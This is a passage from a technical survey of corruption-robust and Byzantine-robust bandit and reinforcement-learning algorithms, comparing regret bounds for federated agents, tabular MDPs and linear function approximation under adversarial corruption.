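Mitra and colleagues prove that regret of order ε√T is unavoidable however many agents there are. The proof uses two arms whose means differ by about ε/√T. Over T rounds, the distribution of an honest agent's rewards differs by only about ε in total variation from what it would be if the other arm were better. The dishonest agents can submit invented records that make up this difference, so the server receives the same mixture of records in both cases, and its regret is of order ε√T in at least one of them. The proof covers algorithms that, like theirs, give every agent the same action in each round. It is an open question whether the ε term also needs a factor of √d.

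Because the server uses the median of θ̂_i·x, it doesn't need a robust estimate of the whole vector θ, which can add an extra factor of √d. In generalized linear bandits the server does need that estimate, and the 1/√M in the bound becomes √(d/M). When contexts change over time, a modified algorithm keeps the original rate.

Other aggregation rules have weaker guarantees so far. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the agents' vectors. This rule tolerates any dishonest minority, but its regret bound grows like T^(3/4), faster than the √T bound for a learner with enough data of its own.

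*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (2022) uses a median of means, which averages reports within groups and takes the median of the group averages. The clients' own reward distributions differ, and the goal is to learn the global one. Regret is then of order log T only relative to an unavoidable error margin. The margin remains because honest clients' reports settle at different values, so their spread doesn't vanish with more data, and a dishonest client can always avoid detection by reporting a value within that spread.

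### Recommendations and blocking

Without a server, agents must judge their neighbours themselves. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) considers M honest agents and m dishonest ones who send each other only the names of arms. Each honest agent permanently explores its own share of about K/M arms and occasionally asks a random neighbour to recommend another arm to try. If everyone is honest, all agents eventually learn of the best arm through these recommendations. Each agent then chooses among about K/M arms instead of all K, and its regret falls to order (K/M)·log T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best arms.

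A single dishonest agent can cancel this gain by recommending one bad arm after another. An earlier algorithm therefore blocks a neighbour for a while if its recommended arm performs poorly. Each dishonest agent can then impose only a constant number of bad arms in the long run, and if every pair of agents can communicate, regret is of order

(K/M + m)·log T/Δ,

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. With 100 arms, 20 honest agents and three dishonest ones, an agent effectively faces about eight arms. Unlike the median, this method doesn't need an honest majority, because an agent tests every recommendation on its own rewards.

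Blocking can backfire in a sparser network. Early on, honest agents also recommend bad arms by mistake, so they block each other. Vial and colleagues construct an example with as many arms as honest agents, in which the honest agents form a line and all share one dishonest neighbour. The dishonest neighbour can keep them blocking one another for so long that the agent at the far end has nearly linear regret until about round exp(exp(M/3)), which is more than 10²³ for 12 agents.

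In their remedy, an agent blocks a neighbour only if the arm that neighbour recommended does badly and the agent's own choice of best arm hasn't changed recently. An agent whose favourite is still changing has little basis for judging others. With this rule, m in the bound becomes the number of dishonest agents directly connected to the agent, provided the network connects the honest agents. In simulations on random networks, the older blocking rule sometimes did worse than no blocking when half of all pairs were connected, and worse than learning alone when a quarter were. The new rule did better than no blocking at every density tested.

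### Trimming the neighbours' reports

Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, let neighbours exchange reward totals instead of recommendations. Their algorithm, DeMABAR, uses BARBAR's epochs with lengths fixed in advance. At the end of each epoch, an agent averages its neighbourhood's reports on each arm after discarding the highest and lowest. If every agent can reach every other, the bound on an honest agent's regret is of order

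(1/(1 − 2ε)) · [Σ_a log² T/(M·Δ(a)) + K log T/(M·Δ)],

leaving out terms that don't depend on T. It has no separate term for the lies, so it falls towards zero as M grows.

That is hard to reconcile with the ε√T lower bound. Mitra's theorem doesn't formally cover DeMABAR, whose agents draw their arms separately, but the same disguise works against it. The two results conflict once the number of agents M exceeds roughly (log T)²/ε², which is about 19,000 for ε = 0.1 and a million rounds. The likely cause is a step in DeMABAR's proof that writes each surviving dishonest average as a mixture of two honest ones. This step seems to assume that the weights are independent of the rewards, but a dishonest agent's report determines which honest averages are discarded, so the weights depend on the rewards.

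The bound may well be right for smaller networks. Hu and colleagues also cite a lower bound of order Σ log T/((1 − 2ε)·M·Δ(a)) from a 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues, which is about a factor of log T below their own bound.

When Hu and colleagues simulated a network with two dishonest agents, DeMABAR did about as well as having each honest agent run Tsallis-INF on its own. They expect DeMABAR to have a clearer advantage in larger networks, but for a small group with a few dishonest agents, learning alone is a strong alternative.

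### When the rewards themselves are false

Cooperation is more dangerous if an adversary corrupts rewards at the source, because then no agent can rely on its own data. Let C_inf now include the changes planned for all M agents. Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, prove that team regret of order C_inf is unavoidable for any algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean rewards. Their algorithm has team regret of order M·C_inf + K/Δ, up to logarithms.

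The corruption term has no factor K because the epoch lengths are fixed, as in BARBAT. Corruption of C_s in an epoch of N_s rounds again creates an error of order C_s/N_s. The error's influence falls by a factor of 16 with each later epoch, while the epoch length grows by a factor of 4. An agent can't play bad arms in more rounds than the epoch has, so its losses in later epochs are of order C_s/4, C_s/16 and so on, which sum to order C_s regardless of the number of arms.

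The factor M arises because the agents divide the exploration. To reduce communication, a leader assigns each agent about K/M arms to explore, plus the arm that currently looks best. An adversary can use its whole corruption budget on the one agent that explores the best arm. In an epoch of N rounds, this shifts the arm's average by C_inf/N. All M agents then act on the false average for about N rounds, so each loses about C_inf and the team loses M·C_inf.

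If every agent explores every arm, each arm's average is taken over M times as many pulls, so the same corruption moves it by only C_inf/(MN). Each agent then loses C_inf/M and the team loses C_inf, which matches the lower bound. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* achieves this rate, as do Hu and Chen with a multi-agent version of BARBAT. Hu and Chen's comparison table lists a regret of C_inf/M per agent next to Liu, Li and Li's M·C_inf for the whole team, which makes the improvement look like a factor of M² when it is M.

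Ghaffari and colleagues also allow agents to have different sets of arms, as when a product is on sale in only some countries. The corruption term becomes (M/M_min)·C_inf, where M_min is the smallest number of agents that share an arm. With 100 agents and an arm that only five can play, the factor is 20. To get this rate, the agents must divide each agent's reward total for an arm by its probability of playing that arm, which gives every agent equal influence. If they pool the rewards without this weighting, an agent that plays the arm far more than the others dominates the average, and so does any corruption of its rewards. The proven corruption term is then M·C_inf.

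In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, Shi (2026) argues that sharing raw data among M agents can multiply corruption by M, because a false reward enters M datasets and counts once in each. The paper assumes a strong adversary with a corruption budget of C for the whole team. If every agent adds everyone's raw rewards to its own dataset, the bound on team regret has a corruption term of M·C. If agents share only running totals or recommendations, the term is C.

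This conclusion is doubtful. Adding everyone's raw rewards gives each agent the same average as combining everyone's totals. With ten agents who each pull an arm 100 times, changing one reward by 1 moves that average by 1/1,000 under either method. The factor M appears in the upper bound because the proof counts the copies of corrupted rewards in all M datasets and then applies that sum to each dataset. The matching lower bound uses an adversary that lowers the better arm's mean by C/(8T) in as many as MT pulls. The total corruption can therefore reach M·C/8, which exceeds the budget C when M is greater than 8. Shi's simulations show regret growing with M under raw sharing, but probably because those agents use a confidence radius widened by M·C. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) repeats the claim that raw sharing makes regret grow with both the budget and the number of agents.

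Shi's paper also considers corruption so heavy that C is proportional to MT, which makes sublinear regret impossible without verification. If the team can verify some rewards, the adversary can't alter them. Agents attach confidence intervals to their recommendations, computed only from verified rewards. After order K log(MT)/Δ² verifications, the agents can identify the best arm from these intervals, and the regret bound no longer depends on C. For ten agents, two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the team would verify about 3,200 of ten million rewards, ignoring constants.

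### Dishonest agents in reinforcement learning

In an MDP, agents visit each state a different number of times, so the server must combine reports based on unequal amounts of data. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles both agents that explore for the server and agents that submit logged data. Its online algorithm, Byzan-UCBVI, is optimistic about poorly explored actions, while its offline algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, is pessimistic about them. Both use the Weighted-Clique subroutine to make their estimates robust to false reports.

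Policy gradient methods instead adjust a policy's parameters in the direction estimated to raise its expected reward. Agents can share these directions without revealing the trajectories behind them. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a method converges if fewer than half of the agents are faulty or adversarial. The method relies on a trusted server, which is a single point of failure. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan and Fan, 2024) removes the server, and in its experiments learning still speeds up as more agents take part. These guarantees are for convergence and don't bound regret, the reward the agents lose while they learn.

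## Exploration in tabular MDPs with corrupted rewards and transitions

A tabular MDP has S states and A actions, few enough for the learner to keep separate records for each state-action pair. An adversary that falsifies a reward corrupts one observation, but one that falsifies a transition also sends the learner to a different state, which changes what the learner sees and earns for the rest of the episode. Much stronger guarantees are therefore possible against false rewards than against false transitions.

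The numerical examples below use 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, unless they say otherwise.

### Arbitrary rewards and arbitrary transitions

If the transitions are fixed, the learner can achieve low regret even when the adversary chooses every reward. A policy's probability of visiting each state-action pair then stays the same across episodes, and these probabilities form its occupancy measure. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, so the learner can run follow-the-regularized-leader over occupancy measures instead of arms.

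In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, Li and Tsuchiya (2026) proved a regret bound of order H√(SAT), up to logarithms, when the transitions are fixed but unknown. This matches the lower bound for MDPs with fixed rewards, so arbitrary rewards barely increase the learner's regret in the long run. However, the bound has another term of order H²S³A²·max{SA, H²}, and the paper counts a state separately at each step, which makes S equal to 100 in the example. That term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about a trillion episodes have passed.

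The approach fails if the transitions change between episodes. Suppose a policy earns 1 for getting through two gates in a row, and both gates are open in odd episodes and shut in even ones. The policy earns 0.5 on average. A learner that has tested the gates separately estimates that each is open half the time, multiplies the two probabilities and predicts 0.25. If another policy always earns 0.4, the learner chooses it and earns 0.1 less per episode on average, however much data it has.

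The best policy may also have to depend on earlier states, not just the current one. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five episodes alternate between two sets of transitions. An early state reveals which set applies, but the learner then passes through a state that looks the same in both. A policy that depends only on the current state has an average loss of at least 2/5, while one that also uses the earlier state has zero loss.

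Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that sublinear regret is computationally hard to achieve when an adversary chooses all the transitions, even if the learner sees them after each episode. Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner that sees only its own trajectories must have regret of at least order min{T, √(2^H·T)} over T episodes of H steps each. For a million episodes, this expression is about 32,000 when H is 10 and reaches its maximum of one million when H is 20.

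A combination lock shows where the exponent comes from. The learner chooses between two actions at each step, and a secret sequence of H actions keeps it on the right track. One wrong action puts it on the wrong track permanently. Each step has one state for each track, but the adversary swaps the two at random in every episode, so the learner can't tell which track it is on. The right track leads to a win slightly more often than the wrong one. Only the final result carries information, so the learner faces a bandit with 2^H arms.

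Wang and colleagues show that regret can still be sublinear in T, even against policies with a memory. The optimal rate is √((SA)^H·T), where S counts the states at each step. With two states, two actions and 10 steps, this rate exceeds a million over a million episodes. Their algorithm, AD-FTRL, estimates how often a policy would produce an observed trajectory by multiplying that policy's action probabilities along the trajectory and dividing by the learner's own. It doesn't need to estimate transitions, because the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. But with two actions and 10 steps, a learner that acts uniformly at random has to weight some observations by 2^10 = 1,024, and this variance makes the regret exponential in H.

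### Corrupted MDPs with a known budget

The corrupted-MDP model avoids these exponential rates by limiting the adversary to a total budget C and measuring regret in the underlying MDP. In their paper on episodic reinforcement learning, Lykouris and colleagues define C as the number of corrupted episodes, while Wei and colleagues define it as the sum of the changes to the Bellman operator. Wu and colleagues proved in 2021 that regret of order C is unavoidable.

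If the learner knows C, it can modify UCBVI, the standard optimistic algorithm for tabular MDPs. UCBVI estimates rewards and transitions by averaging, then applies the Bellman equation backwards from the last step. At each state-action pair it adds a bonus for uncertainty, and it always plays the action with the highest resulting value. Lykouris and colleagues widen the bonus to order

H√(log(SAHT/δ)/N) + C·H²/N,

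where N is the number of visits to the pair. The second term is the counterpart of the C/n that protected arm elimination. A corrupted episode can contain up to H false visits to one pair, and each can shift the estimated value by up to H.

Over all the visits to one pair, the terms C/N add up to about C·ln T. With SA pairs, the regret is of order

√(SAT) + SA·C,

up to powers of H, logarithms and a term S²A. If C is unknown, the learner can set the budget to √(T/(SA)), about 141 in the example. Its regret is then of order √(SAT), about 7,100 without the omitted factors, as long as no more than 141 episodes are corrupted.

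### Combining optimism with elimination

Lykouris and colleagues wanted an algorithm that adapts to an unknown corruption level C and has lower regret when the suboptimality gaps are large. For bandits, the layered race does this by removing an arm from the faster layers when a slower layer eliminates it. But elimination alone explores an MDP poorly, even when the data is uncorrupted.

Their counterexample is another combination lock, this time with fixed transitions. In each of H states, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to a dead end. Only the right action in the last state gives a reward. Consider a learner that eliminates actions it can prove are bad and chooses uniformly among the rest. Until it first opens the lock, its data look like data from an MDP in which every reward is zero and every action is optimal. It therefore can't safely eliminate any action, and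 random play opens the lock with probability A^(−H) per episode. Lykouris and colleagues prove that such a learner has regret of at least T/8 for all T up to A^H/4. With two actions and 20 steps, the bound applies for about 262,000 episodes. An optimistic learner heads for the states it has the least data on, so it works its way through the lock.

Their algorithm, SUPERVISED.C, therefore runs an optimistic learner in each layer and restricts it to actions that the slower layers haven't ruled out:

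1. Before each episode, go through the layers from slowest to fastest. Each layer computes upper and lower bounds on the value of every action.
2. Each layer passes on to the next faster one only those actions whose upper bound reaches the best lower bound.
3. Start the episode in layer 1. Before each action, switch from the current layer ℓ to a slower layer n with probability 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH), and never switch back to a faster one.
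4. Add the episode to the data of the layer that was in charge at the end.

Layer ℓ receives about a 2^(−ℓ) share of the episodes, so layers with 2^ℓ ≥ C get only a few corrupted episodes. The switching in step 3 has no counterpart in bandits. If each layer played whole episodes, a fast layer with corrupted estimates could visit states that the slow layers never reach, and the slow layers would have no data to correct it. Switching mid-episode lets a slow layer take over in those states.

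Optimistic learners also stop trying an action once it looks unpromising, often before they can prove that it is bad. Each layer ℓ therefore computes bounds from its own episodes and from all layers' episodes, adding a margin for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes to the latter. It then uses the tighter bound.

Up to powers of H and logarithms, the regret is of order

C·min{√(SAT), G} + S²A·C + SA·C²,

where G is a sum of inverse gaps between actions. The factor C in the first term has the same cause as in the layered race.

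The bound guarantees nothing once C exceeds √(T/(SA)), since C·√(SAT) and SA·C² both reach T at that point. Even when G is small, the C² term limits the guarantee to C of order √T or less. In the worst case, widened UCBVI with a budget of √(T/(SA)) does better over the whole range of C for which SUPERVISED.C has a guarantee. The advantage of SUPERVISED.C is that its regret grows only logarithmically with T when gaps are large and few episodes are corrupted.

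### Treating policies as arms

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* removes the product of C and √T by running BARBAR with each policy as an arm. This is difficult because BARBAR's corruption term is proportional to the number of arms, and the example has 5^100 policies, about 10^70.

The paper's exploration routine, ESTALL, collects samples of each state-action pair and reuses them to simulate trajectories for any policy. The number of episodes it needs to estimate every policy's value to within ε + C·ε² is proportional to log(number of policies)/ε². For 5^100 policies, the logarithm is about 161. If transition corruption exceeds about 1/ε, the routine fails to finish on time, which signals the learner to repeat the exploration.

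Write C_L for the corruption of rewards (or losses) and C_P for that of transitions. Against an adversary that acts before the learner draws its policy, the regret is of order

min{√T, G_Π} + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_L),

where G_Π depends on the gaps between policies. Reward corruption alone now costs only order C_L, but transition corruption still enters as a square. Against an adversary that sees every action first, a second algorithm has regret of order √T + (C_P + C_L)². The square can't be improved in a bound of that form, because the strong-adversary limit for bandits applies to MDPs with one step. Both algorithms have to keep track of a vast number of policies, so neither is practical.

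### Choosing a budget by comparing rewards

Wei and colleagues were the first to achieve √T + C without knowing C. Their method, COBE, runs several copies of an algorithm designed for a known budget, such as widened UCBVI:

1. Set k so that 2^k is about √(T/(SA)). Start copies k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on, where copy i assumes that total corruption is at most 2^i.
2. In each episode, draw copy i with probability α_i = 2^(k−i−1) for i > k. Use copy k otherwise, which is at least half the time.
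3. Divide each copy's total reward by α_i to estimate what it would have earned by playing every episode.
4. Compare every pair of copies. If the one with the smaller budget has earned less than the other by more than their regret bounds and random error allow, the smaller budget must be too low.
5. In that case, drop copy k, raise k by one and restart all the others from scratch.

Sampling keeps the bonuses small for copies with large corruption budgets. If k = 8, copy 10 has a budget of 1,024 units of corruption but runs in only an eighth of the episodes. It should therefore be exposed to at most about 128 units, so its bonus needs to cover only that amount plus a margin for random variation. The same limit of about 2^(k−1) units applies to every copy above k.

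The regret bound follows from the reward comparison. Suppose that C exceeds 2^k but the test hasn't yet failed:

1. Let i be the first copy with 2^i ≥ C, and α its share of the episodes. Then 1/α is of order C/2^k.
2. Copy i is valid, so the regret in its own episodes is of order √(SA·αT) + SA·2^k.
3. Because the test hasn't failed, no copy with a smaller budget can have done much worse. Their regret is at most of order 1/α times that of copy i, which is √(SAT/α) + SA·C, plus the regret their own bounds allow.
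4. Since 2^k is at least √(T/(SA)), the term √(SAT/α) is at most of the order of the geometric mean of √(SAT) and SA·C, so it never exceeds the larger of the two.

Once 2^k reaches C, the test is very unlikely to fail again, so there are only about log T restarts. The total regret is of order √(SAT) + SA·C, up to powers of H, logarithms and a term S²A. This is the same rate as for a known budget. With C = 1,000 in the example, this bound is about 57,000 without the omitted factors, while the bound for SUPERVISED.C is far above a million.

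Comparing rewards also has a cost. Detecting a difference between copies takes regret of order √T, so COBE loses the logarithmic rate that its copies may have on easy problems. A second algorithm, G-COBE, restores it when the starting state is fixed:

1. Run the copies for a limited time, of order 4^k episodes. Take the policy that copy k played most often as the candidate.
2. Play the candidate most of the time, and occasionally run COBE on all the other policies. Keep estimating how far ahead the candidate is, and explore less if the lead is large.
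3. If the lead becomes too small, raise k and look for a new candidate.
4. Once 4^k reaches order T, use plain COBE for the remaining episodes.

Its regret is of order min{√T, 1/Δ} + C, where Δ is the gap in value between the best policy and the second-best. This gap can be much smaller than the gaps between actions. If the best policy visits a state in only 1 percent of episodes, and the wrong action there lowers the value by 0.1, then Δ is at most 0.001 and 1/Δ is at least 1,000, which is no better than √T over a million episodes. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and only the √T bound remains. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the less demanding quantity G could replace 1/Δ.

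### Why the adversary has to move first

COBE is consistent with the strong-adversary limit because Wei and colleagues' adversary must fix an episode's corruption before the learner draws a copy. An adversary that could see the draw could corrupt only the episodes of one copy. If it chose copy 10, that copy would receive all 1,000 units of corruption instead of about 125, and its bonus wouldn't cover them. Step 3 of COBE would also multiply each false reward by 1/α = 8, the same kind of amplification Di and Gu describe in linear bandits.

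### Arbitrary rewards with corrupted transitions

COBE's regret bound grows with reward corruption, so it is linear in T if the rewards change arbitrarily throughout, even with fixed transitions. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) achieves regret of order √T + C_P, where C_P measures corruption in the transitions only, for any sequence of rewards. Like Tsallis-INF's main bound, this one measures regret in the corrupted environment, which here includes both rewards and transitions. Converting it to regret in the uncorrupted MDP adds at most a term of the order of the total corruption, as with Ito's bound for bandits. The result therefore implies COBE's rate of √T + C, but COBE's rate does not imply this result.

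The algorithm works with losses and occupancy measures, and divides each observed loss by u, an upper bound on the probability of visiting that state and action. This is safe when transitions are fixed. But if u is 1/1,000 and the adversary diverts the learner to that state, the algorithm counts a loss of 1 as 1,000 and badly underrates a good policy that often visits the state.

Subtracting a bonus of about c_t/u from the estimated loss could cancel this error, where c_t is the transition corruption in episode t, but the learner knows at most the total C_P. Jin and colleagues therefore group the values of u for each state into ranges between consecutive powers of 2. The learner subtracts 4H/u only in the first C_P/(2H) episodes in which u falls into a given range. These needn't be the episodes that the adversary corrupted, because only the totals matter. The learner visits the state with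 probability at most u, so each bonus adds at most 4H to the regret on average, and the total is at most 2C_P for each state and range.

A more general form of model selection then removes the need to know C_P, as long as the adversary fixes all its choices before the first episode. A refined version of the algorithm has regret of order

min{√T, U + √(U·C_L)} + C_P,

where U is the gap-dependent regret without corruption. The learner doesn't need to know U or C_L for this bound, but it does need to know C_P.

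### A few steps that are always adversarial

A corruption budget is a poor model of a network with one unreliable router. If the transition at one step of every episode is arbitrary, C_P grows in proportion to T and all the corruption bounds become linear in T. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) instead assumes that transitions are arbitrary at m fixed steps and follow fixed distributions at all the others. It allows arbitrary losses at every step.

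Ordinary occupancy measures do not work here because the adversary can change how often a policy reaches each later state. The paper's algorithm instead records what happened at the unreliable steps, for example that the learner took action a in state x and arrived in state y. Given that such a transition is possible, the probability of reaching any later state depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions. The learner optimizes over these conditional probabilities and treats the chance that the transition is possible as part of the loss.

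If the unreliable steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, its regret is of order H√((SA)^(m+1)·T), even against policies that use the past. With one such step in the example, this is about 500,000, ignoring logarithms, while the largest possible regret is 10 million. A second algorithm has regret of order H√(S³·A^(m+1)·T), but only against policies that ignore the past. This bound is smaller only when m is at least 3. If the learner doesn't know which steps are unreliable, the paper's general method still works, but its regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

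### Fixed, corrupted and arbitrary losses in one algorithm

Best-of-both-worlds algorithms for MDPs usually assume that the transitions are uncorrupted. Jin and Luo obtained the first such result in 2020 for known transitions, and extended it to unknown transitions with Huang in 2021. These algorithms optimize over all occupancy measures at once, which is slow in large MDPs. Policy optimization is faster because it runs a separate bandit-style update in each state. Dann and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can also achieve best-of-both-worlds guarantees.

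The self-bounding argument behind Tsallis-INF carries over, so the regret under loss corruption is again of order U + √(U·C_L). For policy optimization with known transitions, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, prove such a bound with

U = Σ H²·log²T / Δ(x, a),

summed over all states x and suboptimal actions a, where Δ(x, a) is the gap between a and the best action in x. The same algorithm has regret of order √T for arbitrary losses, and less if the losses change slowly or the best policy's total loss is small.

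*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), by the same three authors, obtains similar results when the learner also has to estimate the transitions. Its U is much larger, of order H⁴S²A·log²T/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. These papers also count states separately at each step, so S = 100. If every gap is 0.1, U is about 400,000 for known transitions and 5 billion for unknown ones, ignoring logarithms, while the largest possible regret over a million episodes is 10 million. Some extra regret is unavoidable, since even a learner facing the same losses in every episode has to find out where its actions lead.

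*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) proves bounds of the form U + √(U·C_L) for a learner that sees only the total loss of each episode. All these results require losses with a fixed range. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

The table lists the main bounds without logarithmic factors. It also omits factors of S, A and H, except in the rows for arbitrary transitions. C measures corruption in both rewards and transitions.

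| Method | Rewards | Transitions | Must know | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Tsuchiya | Arbitrary | Fixed | – | √T |
| Policy optimization | Corrupted | Fixed | – | U + √(U·C_L) |
| Widened UCBVI | Corrupted | Corrupted | C | √T + C |
| SUPERVISED.C | Corrupted | Corrupted | – | C·min{√T, G} + C² |
| BARBAR over policies | Corrupted | Corrupted | – | min{√T, G_Π} + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_L) |
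| COBE | Corrupted | Corrupted | – | √T + C |
| G-COBE | Corrupted | Corrupted | – | min{√T, 1/Δ} + C |
| Jin and colleagues | Arbitrary | Corrupted | – | √T + C_P |
| Jin and colleagues, refined | Corrupted | Corrupted | C_P | min{√T, U + √(U·C_L)} + C_P |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Arbitrary | Arbitrary at m consecutive steps | Which steps | H√((SA)^(m+1)·T) |
| AD-FTRL | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | – | √((SA)^H·T) |

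## Reinforcement learning with function approximation under corruption

The regret bounds for tabular MDPs grow with the number of states. A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so a learner that estimated each state separately might have only one observation per state. Function approximation lets the learner generalize across states by choosing its Q-functions from a fixed class, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks, and fitting them to all its data at once. A corrupted observation can then distort the estimates for many other states, just as it can for other arms in a linear bandit.

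The theory relies on assumptions about the MDP and the function class. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a known vector φ(x, a) of d features, and both the mean reward and the probability of each next state are linear in φ. Every policy's Q-function is then also linear in φ. Realizability means the class contains the true Q-function. Bellman completeness is a stronger condition, which requires that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class, so the learner can always fit its regression targets. Linear MDPs satisfy both conditions when the class consists of linear functions of φ.

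The eluder dimension measures how often functions that agree on past data can still disagree on new data. It is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which, at each pair, two functions in the class can differ noticeably despite nearly agreeing on all earlier pairs. It is of order d for linear functions and d² for quadratic ones, up to logarithmic factors.

The regret bounds below are for rewards scaled so that the total in each episode is at most 1. C is again the sum of the Bellman changes, including the factor H.

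### Why least squares fails

LSVI-UCB is the standard optimistic algorithm for linear MDPs. It works backwards from the last step, uses ridge regression to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. With H = 1, it is essentially LinUCB.

Wei and colleagues use an example with one feature to show that no amount of widening the bonus makes this approach robust. In each round, the learner chooses between x and −x, and the true reward equals the number it chooses. For the first 100 rounds, x is 1 and an adversary reverses the sign of every reward, using 200 units of corruption in total. For the remaining 999,900 rounds, x is 0.01 and the adversary leaves the rewards unchanged.

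Least squares estimates the slope as Σ x_i r_i / (λ + Σ x_i²). Each false sample adds −1 to the numerator and each honest one adds 0.0001, so the learner would need a million honest rounds to cancel 100 false ones. A wider bonus doesn't help, because it raises the estimates for x and −x equally. The learner picks the wrong sign throughout, and its regret is about 20,200, whereas √T + C is 1,200. In general, if x drops to √(C/T) after C false rounds, the regret is of order √(CT).

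The error comes from the squared features, which give a sample at x = 1 as much influence as 10,000 samples at x = 0.01. In a tabular MDP, every visit to a state-action pair counts equally, so C uncorrupted visits can cancel C corrupted ones. The example also depends on the available actions changing over time. With a fixed set of actions, the learner could keep replaying the informative ones, as phased elimination does.

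Nonlinear classes have the same problem. When Ye and colleagues bound the squared distance between the fitted function and the true one, corruption adds a term Σ |f̂(z_s) − f(z_s)|·c_s, where z_s is a past state-action pair and c_s is the corruption there. Since predictions lie between 0 and 1, this term can be as large as the total corruption, so the squared confidence radius has to grow by that amount. The regret bound is then of order √(CT). (Ye and colleagues write it as C√T, which is looser than their radius implies.)

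### A wider bonus or clipped features

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the first regret bound for corrupted linear MDPs, of order C²√T. Over a million episodes, this bound guarantees nothing once C exceeds about 32. Wei and colleagues improved on it with two algorithms, and combined each with COBE so that the learner doesn't need to know C.

Robust LSVI-UCB adds a corruption allowance to the bonus and remains efficient. Its regret is of order √(d³HT) + H√T + d·C_sq,inf, where C_sq,inf is T times the root mean square of the corruption per episode. The bound therefore depends heavily on how the adversary spreads its budget. With ten features, ten steps, a million episodes and total corruption C = 1,000, evenly spread corruption adds 10,000 to the bound. Concentrating the same corruption in 50 episodes, at the maximum of 2H = 20 each, adds 1.4 million, which is more than the largest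 possible regret. In the worst case the corruption term grows like √(CT), and the one-feature example shows that this growth is unavoidable for this type of algorithm.

The other algorithm, Robust VARLin, adapts a clipping technique that Zhang, Yang, Ji and Du developed for a different purpose. It keeps every parameter vector whose past prediction errors pass a set of tests. For each test, the algorithm multiplies each error by the corresponding feature vector's component in some direction, clipped to the range from −ℓ to ℓ, and checks that the sum of these products isn't too large. Because of the clipping, C units of corruption can change that sum by at most ℓC, however large the features are.

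In the one-feature example, clipping at ℓ = x gives corrupted and uncorrupted samples equal influence. The tests then rule out the wrong sign after order C/x uncorrupted rounds, whereas least squares needed order C/x². Each round adds 2x to the regret, so the total is of order C. However, the published tests have a constant of 200 and would need over two million rounds in this example.

Robust VARLin has regret of order Hd^4.5·√T + Hd⁴·C, the first additive bound for linear MDPs. With ten features and ten steps, the bound is vacuous until about 100 billion episodes. The algorithm must also find the most optimistic parameters that pass the tests for every direction and every ℓ, and there is no known efficient way to do this.

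### Weighting samples by uncertainty

Ye and colleagues extended the weights of CW-OFUL to MDPs and nonlinear functions. Their algorithm, CR-LSVI-UCB, computes an uncertainty for each new state-action pair z_t:

u_t = sup_f |f(z_t) − f̂_t(z_t)| / √(λ + Σ_s w_s·(f(z_s) − f̂_t(z_s))²),

where f̂_t is the current fit and f ranges over the functions in the confidence set. The uncertainty is large if some function fits the past data about as well as f̂_t but makes a very different prediction at z_t. The sample then gets the weight

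w_t = min{1, α/u_t}.

For linear functions, u_t is essentially the uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x) that CW-OFUL uses.

Before each episode, the learner works backwards through the steps:

1. For each past episode, add the reward at this step to the estimated value of the next state.
2. Fit f̂ to these totals by weighted least squares.
3. Add the bonus β·u(z) and cap the result at 1.

It then plays the action with the highest estimate in each state and computes the new samples' weights.

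To see how the weights limit corruption, let C₁ be the largest total corruption at any one step h, counting only the pairs the learner visited. C₁ is at most C/H. Let f be the uncorrupted regression target.

1. With weights, the corruption term becomes Σ w_s·|f̂(z_s) − f(z_s)|·c_s.
2. Each confidence set lies inside the previous ones, so f̂ and f were both in the set when the learner visited z_s. They differ there by at most about 2β·u_s.
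3. Since w_s·u_s is at most α, the whole term is at most 2αβ·C₁.
4. Choosing α = √(ln N)/C₁ makes this 2β√(ln N), where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class. A radius β of order √(ln N) is then enough, as with honest data.

In the one-feature example with α = 1/200, the 100 false samples get a combined weight of about 0.56. The uncorrupted samples outweigh them after about 8,300 rounds, and the regret is about 360 instead of 20,200.

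The proof must also bound the sum of the weighted uncertainties. CW-OFUL's argument requires that a linear function multiplied by a constant is still linear, but general function classes may lack this property. Ye and colleagues instead group samples with similar uncertainty. The weights within a group are of the same order and nearly cancel, so the bound depends on the ordinary eluder dimension and some extra logarithms.

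With E as the average eluder dimension per step, the regret is of order

H√(E·T·ln N) + E·C.

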